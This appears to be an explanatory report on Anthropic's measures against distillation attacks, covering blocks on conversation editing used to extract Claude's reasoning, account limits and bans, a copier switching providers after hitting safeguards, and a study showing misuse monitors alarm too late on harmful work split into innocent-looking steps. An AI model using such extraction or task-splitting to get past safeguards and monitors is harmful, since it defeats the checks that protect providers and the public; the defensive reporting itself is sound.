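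Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning. It also stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Other software blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. These limits therefore apply to suspicious accounts rather than to all heavy users.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods have reduced the data that copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the estimate refers to reasoning text, so the collection of ordinary answers may have fallen by less. Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises. Because it introduced several measures within a few months, the estimate doesn't show how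 much the tighter limits contributed.

Quick bans also cap how many exchanges an account can make. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of an attack starting. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account would make only about 70 exchanges in that time.

The blocking software wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but a business that sends 10,000 requests a day could still have up to ten blocked. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September 2026. Some developers also had to change their software. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens.

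Copiers can also go to another provider. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. One company's budget doesn't cover what a copier collects elsewhere, which is one reason Anthropic shares information about these campaigns with other AI companies.

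People can also divide harmful work into requests that each look innocent. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found that monitors judging an agent's actions distinguished such conversations from harmless ones well, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But every monitor they tested was poor at raising the alarm after the first harmful step and before the agent achieved the harmful goal.
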